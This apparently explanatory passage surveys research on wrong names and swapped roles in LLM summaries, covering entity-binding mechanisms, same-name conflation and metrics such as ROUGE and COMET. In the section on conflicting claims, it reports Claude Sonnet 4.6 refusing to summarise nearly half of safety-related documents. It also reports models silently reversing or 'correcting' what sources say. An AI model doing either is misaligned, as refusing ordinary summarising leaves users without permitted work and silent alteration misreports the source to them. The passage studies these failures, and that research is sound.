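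A model may add the name of the wrong person. BART fine-tuned on XSum added "George W. Bush" 315 times and "George H. W. Bush" only 25 times. It also added Gorbachev and James Baker, which suggests that many of the articles date from the elder Bush's presidency. If so, BART completed "Bush" with the name of the more familiar president.

### When the source contradicts stored knowledge

In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by replacing true entities with false ones in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. Eight models then summarised the texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. In the paper's example, a student's essay describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period, so a summary that calls him Chinese is true but unfaithful to the essay.

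They planted the false entities in two ways. The "soft" method starts from the vector v that the language model BERT assigns to the entity, and adds random noise:

v̂ = v + α · δ, with δ drawn from N(0, I)

It then substitutes the word in BERT's vocabulary whose vector is most similar to v̂. At the default noise level, α = 0.1, "Einstein" might become "Bohr". In the "hard" method, GPT-4o generates a false entity of the same type and similar length, such as "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein".

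A program sorted the outputs by which of the two names they contained. These are the results for GPT-4o's summaries under the soft method.

| Outcome | False entity present | True entity present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness adherence | Yes | No | 10.66% |
| Harmful factuality | No | Yes | 5.35% |
| Dual presence | Yes | Yes | 0.65% |
| Entity omission | No | No | 83.34% |

The 5.35% rate looks small mainly because a summary leaves out most of the entities in a text. GPT-4o had replaced the false name with the true one in about a third of the cases where at least one of the two appeared. Under the hard method, the rate was 2.11% overall and about a tenth among cases where either name appeared. The soft method replaces even a full name with a single word, so its substitutions may look more like mistakes that need correcting.

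The rate also varied with an entity's position. GPT-4o restored 11.81% of the entities in the first quarter of a text, 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to early tokens, but they point out that Wikipedia articles tend to put the most important facts first. Their figures favour the second explanation, because most of the apparent effect of position comes from which entities the summaries mention. Summaries omitted 71% of the altered entities from the first quarter and 95% of those from the last. Among the cases where either name appeared, the restored share fell much less steeply, from 41% to 31% to 21%. In the rephrasing task, where models keep far more of the text, the corresponding shares were 22%, 24% and 21%.

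Repeated names are another complication, because if the later mentions still had the true name, a model could have copied it from the source without overriding anything. In the first quarter, 46% of the entities occurred more than once in the text. When Li and colleagues excluded repeated entities, GPT-4o's rate there under the hard method fell from 4.39% to 1.67%.

Larger models generally restored more true entities, which Li and colleagues attribute to these models' greater knowledge. Under the soft method, GPT-4o's rate was nearly twice GPT-4o mini's 2.81%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's rate was 4.78%, compared with 1.88% for the 1-billion-parameter one. But o4-mini had the highest rate of all, 7.65%, while o1 had 3.88%. Instructing the models to use only the given text, and not their "interior knowledge", roughly halved the rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

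*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, September 2026) found a much weaker effect. The researchers used sets of facts about Czech and Slovak topics, written as "subject | predicate | object". They made a counterfactual version of each set by swapping in other real entities, and a fictional version by swapping in invented ones. Nine open-weight models turned these facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of each output from 1 to 5.

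On the 912 items that had all three versions, counterfactual input scored only 0.049 points lower than factual input, and fictional input 0.030 points lower. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave a counterfactual gap of 0.177 points but agreed less well with human annotators. Even the smaller gap may be an artefact, because both judges scored somewhat more generously when the input was true. Wrong entities appeared in only 0.6% to 0.7% of the large models' outputs, whether or not the models had classified the input as true. Models did override the input in individual cases, as when Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the historical date, 1620.

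In October 2026, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, looked at whole claims instead of single entities. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each pair identical except for its central claim. In one version the claim agreed with what models accept as true, and in the other it conflicted. Every document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The measure is the difference in how often a model reports the two versions faithfully:

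FaithGap = faithful rate (agreeing claim) − faithful rate (conflicting claim)

Under a plain instruction to summarise, the 22 model versions had gaps from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, but its main failure was refusing, which counts as unfaithful. On the documents about safety and social bias, it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. Tülu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed 6.2% of such claims before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and 46.9% afterwards.

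These figures probably overstate the risk for an ordinary name. When Zahraei and colleagues had models answer a question about each document instead of summarising it, the average gap across 19 open-weight versions was 30.6 points on safety-related content, 9.5 on plain facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on questions of opinion or unsettled science. Retraining a model without safety data also made it more faithful on safety-related documents, but slightly less faithful on plain facts and mathematics. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training is the main reason models override a document on sensitive topics, and that stored knowledge is the main reason elsewhere.

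All of these studies found that models replaced information in the source with information from their weights. Their findings differ on the effect of model size and on whether an instruction helps.

| | Li and colleagues | Kochelka and colleagues | Zahraei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Mostly restored more true entities | Lost less faithfulness on counterfactual input: 0.02 points for large models, 0.07 for small ones | Had larger gaps: 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 26.1 for the 70B version |
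| Instruction to follow the source | Roughly halved the rate in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Made no real difference | Helped most models but made 5 of 15 worse |

Differences in design explain part of this. Li and colleagues' basic prompt was just "Summarize the given text", so a warning against outside knowledge added a new restriction. Kochelka and colleagues' basic prompt already limited the models to the given facts. Their task also left less room for overriding, because turning a short list of facts into a sentence requires little selection or rewording.

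The results also fit the idea that a model overrides a source only when it has a confident alternative. Wikipedia's subjects are among those that models have stored best, whereas even the largest models in the Czech and Slovak study correctly classified input as factual, fictional or counterfactual only 52% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The absence of a gap on matters of opinion also fits this idea. But it doesn't explain why the large models rendered input they had classified as counterfactual almost as faithfully as input they had classified as true. Perhaps models can detect a wrong date more easily than they can produce the right one.

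### Would a reader want the correction?

Some corrections are welcome. If the court report misspells Weiss as "Wiess" once and spells it correctly elsewhere, few readers would want the summary to repeat the error, and the source supports the change. Cao and colleagues argue that true additions can supply useful background, and that argument extends to corrections of plain factual mistakes.

Correcting a mistake in the source may remove what the reader needs to see. A teacher who asks for a summary of the essay on Confucius would get one that hides the student's error. A lawyer who wants to challenge an inaccurate report needs to know what it got wrong. Li and colleagues also planted the errors themselves, so restoring the original entity was always correct in their experiment. In ordinary use, an unfamiliar name in the source may be right, and the model may replace it with a more famous one.

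Zahraei and colleagues distinguish requests to report what a source claims from requests for advice, where they accept that a model should intervene. Even in a report, they count a summary as faithful if it states the source's claim and then adds a separate disclaimer. A summary of the court report could give Monday as the day of the lawsuit and then note that it was actually Tuesday. Including both versions is not enough if readers can't tell that the source made the mistake. In an example from Li and colleagues, a text calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, and a model renders this as "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro".

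Instructions to stick to the source can rule out open disagreement with it. Zahraei and colleagues tested a prompt that forbade models to add any knowledge, opinion or judgement, which excluded disclaimers as well as silent corrections. Before this change, Gemma 3 12B had often reported a conflicting claim accurately and then openly disagreed with it. With the new prompt, its faithfulness on documents about safety and social bias fell by 26.3 points.

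## Why does a model give the right name the wrong role, or merge two people into one?

Parametric knowledge explains how Karl Braun could get into a summary of the court report, but not the error "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez", where both names come from the source. To get this right, a model has to track who is the plaintiff and who is the defendant. Researchers call this internal linking of entities to their attributes and roles "entity binding". They have worked out much of how it operates in short artificial texts, such as lists of people and the foods they love. Binding failures plausibly also cause swapped names in real summaries, but this is an inference.

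### Tags that link a person to a place

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates the vector in a series of layers. Information moves between tokens through attention. In each layer, a token's vector produces a query q, and that token and every earlier one produce a key k and a value v. Leaving out some constants, the model then adds this sum to the token's vector:

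Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(q · kⱼ)

In attention, the tokens whose keys best match a token's query contribute most to that token's vector. When a model processes "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss", the vector for "Weiss" can therefore include information about Lopez and the lawsuit. The vector for "Lopez" can't include information from "Weiss", because a token receives nothing from later tokens.

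Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how two families of open models, LLaMA and Pythia, store such links. In their main task, the text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and a question asks which city Bob lives in. They found that the models add a matching tag, called a binding ID, to the two members of each pair. For the k-th pair, with entity e and attribute a, the vectors are:

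Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)  Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the person and the country, and the b terms represent only which person goes with which country. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose b term corresponds to Bob's.

If this account is right, swapping the tags should reverse who lives where without changing any name. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to one vector and subtracted it from the other. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA still gave the original answer.

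| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Swapping one set of tags therefore produces something very like a role inversion, in which every pairing is reversed but the names don't change. The failure can also be gradual. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the two tags close together in a smaller LLaMA model, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than picking one of the two countries at random. They did not show that tags drift together in ordinary text, and they found one question-answering task in which the model used a different binding method.

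### How a question finds its answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed the retrieval step in larger models, mainly Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and a question asks what one of them believes a container holds. They call the process a lookback:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second.
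2. Attention copies the IDs of the character and container to the drink's token. There they act as an address, stored next to a payload, the information that the model will need later.
3. When the question names a character and a container, attention copies the same IDs to the last token of the prompt, where they act as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address, and attention brings the payload forward.

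The model does this twice. The first payload is the drink's ordering ID, which then serves as the pointer to the drink itself.

To test this, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two stories and copied the last token's internal state from the other story's run into the original's. In their example, the right answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the other. When they copied the state from a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both. At those layers, the state contained only a reference to the first drink in the story, which was beer in the original. When they copied the state from beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then it had retrieved the word.

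The "beer" result resembles a substitution from inside the source, because a misdirected pointer leads to a real item from the text. However, Prakash and colleagues induced the error themselves and used only stories whose questions the model normally answered correctly.

### Four people and what they love

Ordering IDs work well for two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that these IDs become unreliable in longer lists, and that models combine them with two other ways of finding an answer. Suppose a text lists what Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim love, and the question is what Tim loves.

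- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the item from the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name "Tim" and retrieves the item from the group that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that originates from the answer, "tea", and leads back to it.

A pointer from the answer to itself helps when the answer comes before the word that the question repeats. Suppose the text says that Tim loves tea, and the question is "Who loves tea?" Because "Tim" comes before "tea", its token cannot contain any information about tea. But the "tea" token can store a pointer to "Tim", and the model can retrieve that pointer from the earlier "tea" when it processes the question.

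Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired each text with a rearranged version.

| | Original text | Rearranged text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
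| Right answer | Tea | Pie |

They ran the model on the rearranged text and stopped at the last layer before it retrieved "pie". Then they copied the state of the last token into the run on the original text. Each mechanism now predicts a different answer:

| What the copied state contains | Where it leads in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: group 2 | Joe's group | Jam |
| Name: Ann | Ann's group | Ale |
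| Pointer to "pie" | Pete's group | Pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tim's group, as before | Tea |

When the text contained 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answers that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, gave about groups at the beginning and end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. Answers that none of the three predicted tended to come from groups close to the one the positional mechanism indicated, which means the model's positional information was only approximate.

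Gur-Arieh and colleagues put this into a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve, N, whose width σ is greatest near the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of one group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95 against Gemma's actual probabilities. Predictions from the exact position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

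The 20% figure comes from an experiment in which the researchers deliberately made the mechanisms point to different groups, so it is not an error rate. When the mechanisms pointed to the same group, Gemma consistently gave the right answer. But the result suggests what kind of error to expect when the more precise mechanisms fail. In a summary of a hearing with 20 witnesses, the tenth witness's statement would more likely be attributed to the ninth or eleventh than to the first.

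These experiments show how retrieval works in texts built from templates, such as "The toy is in box B". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also varied the wording and inserted filler, up to 10,000 tokens in total. With the most filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and positions in the first half of the list became very blurred, except for the first group. But they deliberately wrote filler with nothing to track, such as "this is a known fact". A real court report mentions other people throughout, and a summariser has to select and reword information as well as retrieve it.

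### Has the model lost the link or failed to use it?

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied errors that models made without any interference. They tested 16 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. Each text paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from a model's internal state.

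When a model answered wrongly, the probe's accuracy was on average 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight words. In some of the errors, therefore, the link was still there but the model failed to use it. When the researchers pushed the internal state towards the probe's answer, accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 16.8 points on average. The probe also failed on most of the wrong answers, which could mean that the model had lost the link or that the probe was too simple to find it. It was also little better than guessing when a later instruction replaced an earlier pairing, as happens in a news report when a new judge takes over a case.

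The strongest model, Qwen2.5 14B, answered 97.9% of the questions correctly and made too few errors to analyse. Ravulapalli and colleagues make no claims about natural text.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found another case in which a model stores information but does not use it to answer a direct question. When Qwen3 32B processes "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the vectors for Bob's sentence also represent the fact that the previous person is tall. The model uses this to work out who came after Alice, but it relies on Alice's own sentence to answer who is tall.

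The limitation matters when one word has to store links to two people. Bogdan and Lindsey asked models to complete a sentence about what either person prepares or consumes, after reading texts such as: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3 32B barely beat chance on 400 such prompts, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person has a separate token to store the link. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly handled the difficult wording.

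This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a sentence's wording can make a model mix up roles, since only the grammar changed. The two strongest models succeeded, which suggests that the problem is not inherent in language models.

In Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments on conversations, Qwen3 32B represented some earlier information as coming from the same speaker as the current turn, rather than permanently marking it as the user's or the assistant's. The representation of a user's statement therefore changed when the assistant began to speak. This may be relevant to speaker misattribution, but Bogdan and Lindsey did not test whether it leads to such errors.

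### Roles in the representation of a whole sentence

The binding studies examined individual tokens. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, asked whether a model's representation of a whole sentence reflects the roles. They started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with two variants:

- "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same roles but different grammar.
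- "The author saved the lawyer" has the same grammar but reversed roles.

In all four models tested (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B), the original sentence's vector was closer to that of the sentence with reversed roles than to that of the sentence with the same roles. People rated the sentence with the same roles as more similar to the original.

This does not mean that the models had no record of the roles. Denning and colleagues took the vector of a single token to represent the sentence, and got similar results when they averaged over all its tokens. If models mark roles by adding a tag, as they do in Feng and Steinhardt's pairs, an average would hide them:

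[f(lawyer) + b(agent)] + [f(author) + b(patient)] = [f(author) + b(agent)] + [f(lawyer) + b(patient)]

The agent acts and the patient is acted upon. Both sides contain the same four terms, so the sum is the same whoever saved whom. This argument is not in the paper, but it would reconcile the paper's results with the binding studies.

A second experiment looked for the roles more directly, using sentences about one person giving something to another in 12 grammatical forms, including "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to." A classifier used the models' vectors to judge whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then tried BERT's attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. With the best head, accuracy was 79%. In that head, attention from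 the verb was stronger to the giver than to the receiver in most of the 12 forms.

BERT could therefore extract roles, though they had little influence on its overall representation of a sentence. Denning and colleagues did not test attention heads in the other models, because their method requires a model that attends to later words as well as earlier ones. All four models are old, and none was trained on human feedback as chat models are. The study also did not test whether a model that represents roles weakly gets them wrong in the text it writes.

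### The same person in both roles

There is little direct evidence on duplication, as in "Karl Weiss sued Karl Weiss". It may have the same cause as role inversion. If a model could not tell which of two people was the plaintiff and filled each role with an independent guess, it would be right a quarter of the time, reverse the roles a quarter of the time and write the same name twice half the time. Duplication is probably much rarer than that in real models, because each name they write affects the probabilities of the next, and their training data rarely names the same person as both plaintiff and defendant.

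Induction heads are another possible cause. These attention heads continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "John Smith" has appeared, they make "Smith" more likely after the next "John". This usually helps a model copy names correctly. But suppose the court report also mentioned a witness called Karl Braun, and the summary had already named Karl Weiss. When the summary reached the witness, the same heads could make "Weiss" more likely after "Karl", which could give the witness the defendant's name. Induction heads are well established, but their role in duplicated names is conjecture.

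### Two men called Dick Hanley

Conflation has been easier to study, at least for people who share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, picked 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. On average, 4.6 people or other entities shared each name. For each name, they retrieved five passages from Wikipedia and told a model to write a biography using only those passages. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to a man known for American football.

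A standard measure called FActScore misses this error. It splits a text y into a set A of small factual statements and calculates the share that the knowledge source C, here Wikipedia, supports. Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, first puts the statements into groups Aᵢ, each containing those that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then checks each group only against Cᵢ, the page of the one person who fits the group best:

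FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) · Σ_{a ∈ A} 1[C supports a]

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) · Σᵢ Σ_{a ∈ Aᵢ} 1[Cᵢ supports a]

The gap between the two scores shows how much a model mixes people up. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
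| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the standard measure because it copied more sentences from the passages. Copying may have helped PEGASUS avoid wrong nationalities, but it does not prevent conflation, because accurate sentences about two people can still combine into a false biography. Using a larger model also made little difference in an automatic version of the test, where Llama 2 70B scored 86.4 on D-FActScore and the 13B version scored 86.0. The larger model included facts about more people without properly separating one person from another.

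A shared name might weaken the lexical mechanism, because "Dick Hanley" leads to two sets of facts. Chiang and Lee did not examine the models' internal states, so this is a guess. The passages contained enough information for the models to tell the men apart, including titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". Both worked examples in the prompt were biographies of a single person, which may have contributed to the errors by encouraging the models to write about only one.

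All these models date from 2023, but shared names still cause errors in a related setting. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested models that carry out tasks such as sending emails and rescheduling meetings. They never picked the wrong tool, but models from every family tested sometimes used the right tool on the wrong target, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. These errors occur in actions rather than in generated text, and emailing the wrong Alex substitutes one person for another rather than merging them.

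The other form of conflation merges people with different names, as in "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss, who will hear the case." Chiang and Lee's results don't cover this form. It could come from the same kind of retrieval failure as role inversion, with the model retrieving the judge's role for the defendant.

### Longer sources and longer summaries

The binding studies suggest that mix-ups depend on the number of similar entities as well as the number of words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle of a list as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. A long report about two people might therefore cause fewer mix-ups than a short one about twenty, but none of the studies above tested this on real summaries.

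Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, measured how length affects faithfulness in general. They had four models summarise Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then split the summaries into small factual statements. An entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, scored how well the source supported each statement. The researchers then averaged the scores within each fifth of a summary.

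When the summaries were 100 to 200 words long, the length of the source made little difference. Three of the four models became less faithful towards the end of their summaries, by about the same amount whether the source was 1,000 or 8,000 tokens long. Vectara found that longer articles produced more hallucinations, but its longer articles were also more complex, which may explain the apparent conflict.

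Output length had a clearer effect. In another test, longer sources got longer summaries, from about 200 words to as many as 2,000. The table shows the scores for two of the models. The drop is the average score for the first four fifths minus the score for the last fifth, in percentage points.

| Model | Source length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
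| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

Llama's drop did not increase steadily with length. It was 11.8 points at 3,000 tokens and 7.5 at 7,000, but a separate experiment at 7,000 gave 10.3, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. Unlike the other three models, Mistral often scored lowest at the beginning.

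Yang and colleagues considered whether summaries in general tend to end with less reliable material, but scores for human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles dipped in the middle and then recovered. They favour the explanation that a model attends more to its own output, and less to the source, as that output grows. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, whereas Mistral attended to all three about equally. This fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation. Summarising the source in chunks and merging the results reduced Llama's drop from 10.3 points to 2.0. That fits too, although chunking shortens both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

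The scoring method could also explain part of the drop. It compares each statement with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines facts from several places might score low.

Yang and colleagues counted unsupported statements of every kind, so their results don't show whether wrong names and roles also become more common towards the end of a text. Name errors did rise late in Thomson and Reiter's basketball stories, but the rise came from guessed fixtures rather than binding errors, so it doesn't answer the question either.

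## Can comparing names and word overlap with the source find the error?

The simplest automatic check looks up each name from the summary in the source. It catches many invented names but misses swapped roles, such as "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez" when the source says Lopez sued Weiss. Scores based on word overlap have much the same weakness. Comparing who did what to whom should work better, but only if a program can extract those relations correctly from both texts.

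### Counting names

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, turned this check into a score. A named-entity recogniser, which is a program that marks the names in a text, lists the entities in the summary h. A matching rule then decides which of them occur in the source s:

precision-source = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

N(h) is the number of entities in the summary, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those that have a match in the source. In one of the paper's examples, a BART summary compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK, but the UK does not appear in the article. Two of the three entities match, so the precision is 2/3.

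The recall counterpart uses a human-written reference summary t instead of the source:

recall-target = N(h ∩ t) / N(t)

Recall against the reference is low when a summary omits names that the reference includes. Recall against the source is a poor measure of errors, since a summary is supposed to leave out most of the source's names. In *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022), one model had a precision of 62% and a source recall of 6%.

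The table shows precision for three summaries of the court report under two matching rules.

| Summary | Faithful? | Precision if the full name must match | Precision if one shared word is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez sued Karl Braun in Oslo. | No | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez in Oslo. | No | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss in Norway. | Yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Nan and colleagues use the looser rule, so that "Barack Obama" in a summary matches "Obama" in the source. But "Karl Braun" also matches, because the source contains "Karl". "Zac Goldwin" and "Nigel Goldsmith", the two garbled versions of Zac Goldsmith's name, would pass too. Neither rule accepts "Norway", because string matching doesn't use the fact that Oslo is in Norway.

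Counts of unsupported names therefore depend heavily on the rule used. Nan and colleagues found an unmatched name in about 68,000 of the 203,540 reference summaries in XSum's training data, while Cao and colleagues counted about 150,000 such summaries. Nan and colleagues also ignore dates, times and numbers, because writers express them in so many ways. This and their loose matching probably explain most of the gap.

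Comparing names also misses errors in pronouns. "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss. He will hear the case" has perfect precision because the error is in "He", which isn't a name. A program could replace pronouns with names before the comparison, but it would sometimes choose the wrong person.

The recogniser also makes mistakes. If it misses a name, that name goes unchecked, and if it marks an ordinary word as a name, it may cause a false alarm. Nan and colleagues found no mistakes when they checked recognition and matching by hand, but only in ten summaries. Recognition may be harder in other languages. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, ran the widely used recogniser spaCy on translations of the same 705 English passages. It found at least one name in 425 of the German versions, 366 of the Korean and 347 of the Chinese. Translations of the same passage should contain roughly the same names,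 so recogniser errors must account for some of the difference.

Even when the matching works, summaries with a near-perfect score can contain many errors. Nan and colleagues found that 99.4% of the names in BART's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had a match in the source. At about five names per summary, at most 3% of the summaries could contain an unmatched name. The FRANK annotation suggests that 6% or 7% of BART's summaries of such articles contained an entity error. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that many of the errors involved names that were in the source. Nan and colleagues expected such errors to be much harder to find and left them for future work.

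### Word overlap

ROUGE, the usual overlap score for summaries, can compare longer word sequences as well as single words. If M is the number of sequences of n words that a summary shares with its reference, and C_h and C_r are the numbers of such sequences in the summary and the reference, then:

ROUGE-n = 2M / (C_h + C_r)

Suppose the reference is "Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss in Oslo".

| Summary | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
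|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez in Oslo. | No | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Karl Weiss was sued by Maria Lopez in Oslo. | Yes | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Maria Lopez sued Karl Braun in Oslo. | No | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Maria Lopez sued Karl Weiss in Norway. | Yes | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The inverted sentence contains all seven words of the reference, so ROUGE-1 is perfect. ROUGE-2 falls to 0.50 because only three of the six word pairs remain: "Maria Lopez", "Karl Weiss" and "in Oslo". But the correct passive sentence scores even lower, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts the inversion. The drop in ROUGE-2 also shrinks as the text gets longer. If a 100-word summary differed from its reference only in this swap, ROUGE-2 would still be about 0.96.

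*MEMWM* (2026), a paper on programs that predict what happens in text-based environments, includes a similar example. In the correct description of a kitchen, a mug is on the countertop and an apple is in the fridge, while in the faulty one they are swapped. Both descriptions use exactly the same words, so a word-overlap score can't distinguish them.

### How COMET scored wrong names

Embedding-based scores compare vectors instead of words, so they should penalise paraphrases less. The best-studied example is COMET, a metric for machine translation. It converts the source, the translation and a human reference translation into vectors, then uses them to predict the rating a person would give. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) tested two versions of COMET on news translated between German and English.

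First they used COMET to choose translations. For each source sentence x, a translation model produced a set S of 100 candidates. The program scored each candidate h with every candidate h′ as a stand-in for the reference, and kept the one with the highest average:

chosen translation = argmax over h of (1/|S|) · Σ COMET(x, h, h′)

If COMET barely penalises some kind of error, it should select translations with that error more often, and it did. About 7% of the numbers were wrong in the translations that the 2020 version selected and about 17% in those that the 2021 version selected, compared with less than 5% for chrF++, a score based mainly on shared character sequences. One selected translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band, and another misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene".

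Amrhein and Sennrich scored the overlap between people's names in each translation and those in a human translation, from 0 to 100. From English to German, translations selected by the 2020 version of COMET scored 54, compared with 62 for those selected by chrF++ and 78 for a second human translation. The recogniser's mistakes lower all three scores. From German to English, COMET and chrF++ differed by only about two points.

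They then changed one thing at a time in a machine translation and measured how far the 2020 version's score fell, using two human translations as references.

| What they replaced | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| A number | −0.111 | −0.079 |
| A name | −0.212 | −0.173 |
| An ordinary noun | −0.496 | −0.509 |
| The whole sentence, with an unrelated one | −1.907 | −2.055 |

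A wrong name lowered the score less than half as much as a wrong noun did. This explains why an earlier shared test had found few problems with how COMET handles numbers. That test compared a correct translation with a copy in which only a number had changed, so even a tiny penalty put the correct version first. When two translations differ in many ways, slightly better wording can outweigh the penalty for a wrong name.

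Amrhein and Sennrich also retrained COMET on about 61,000 additional translations with planted errors and reduced scores. With the largest reduction, some errors in names and numbers now lowered the score more than the same errors in nouns. But the overlap for names from English to German rose only from 54 to 60, still below chrF++. They suspect that COMET's language model gives different numbers, and different rare names, very similar vectors. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) report that adding word-overlap information during training makes neural metrics penalise such errors more.

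### Have later metrics repaired this?

For whole names, there is good evidence of improvement, but only from an easy kind of test. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026), two translation experts planted single errors in correct Greek translations of English sentences. The study tested five general-purpose embedding models, which compare the vectors of the two sentences, and a 2022 version of COMETKiwi, a metric related to COMET that needs no reference translation. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct translation scored higher, so guessing gives about 50%.

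| Planted error | Embedding models: accuracy | COMETKiwi: accuracy | COMETKiwi: average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name replaced | 93–99% | 99% | 0.113 |
| Roles reversed | 69–88% | 99% | 0.156 |
| Number changed | 97–99% | 89% | 0.015 |
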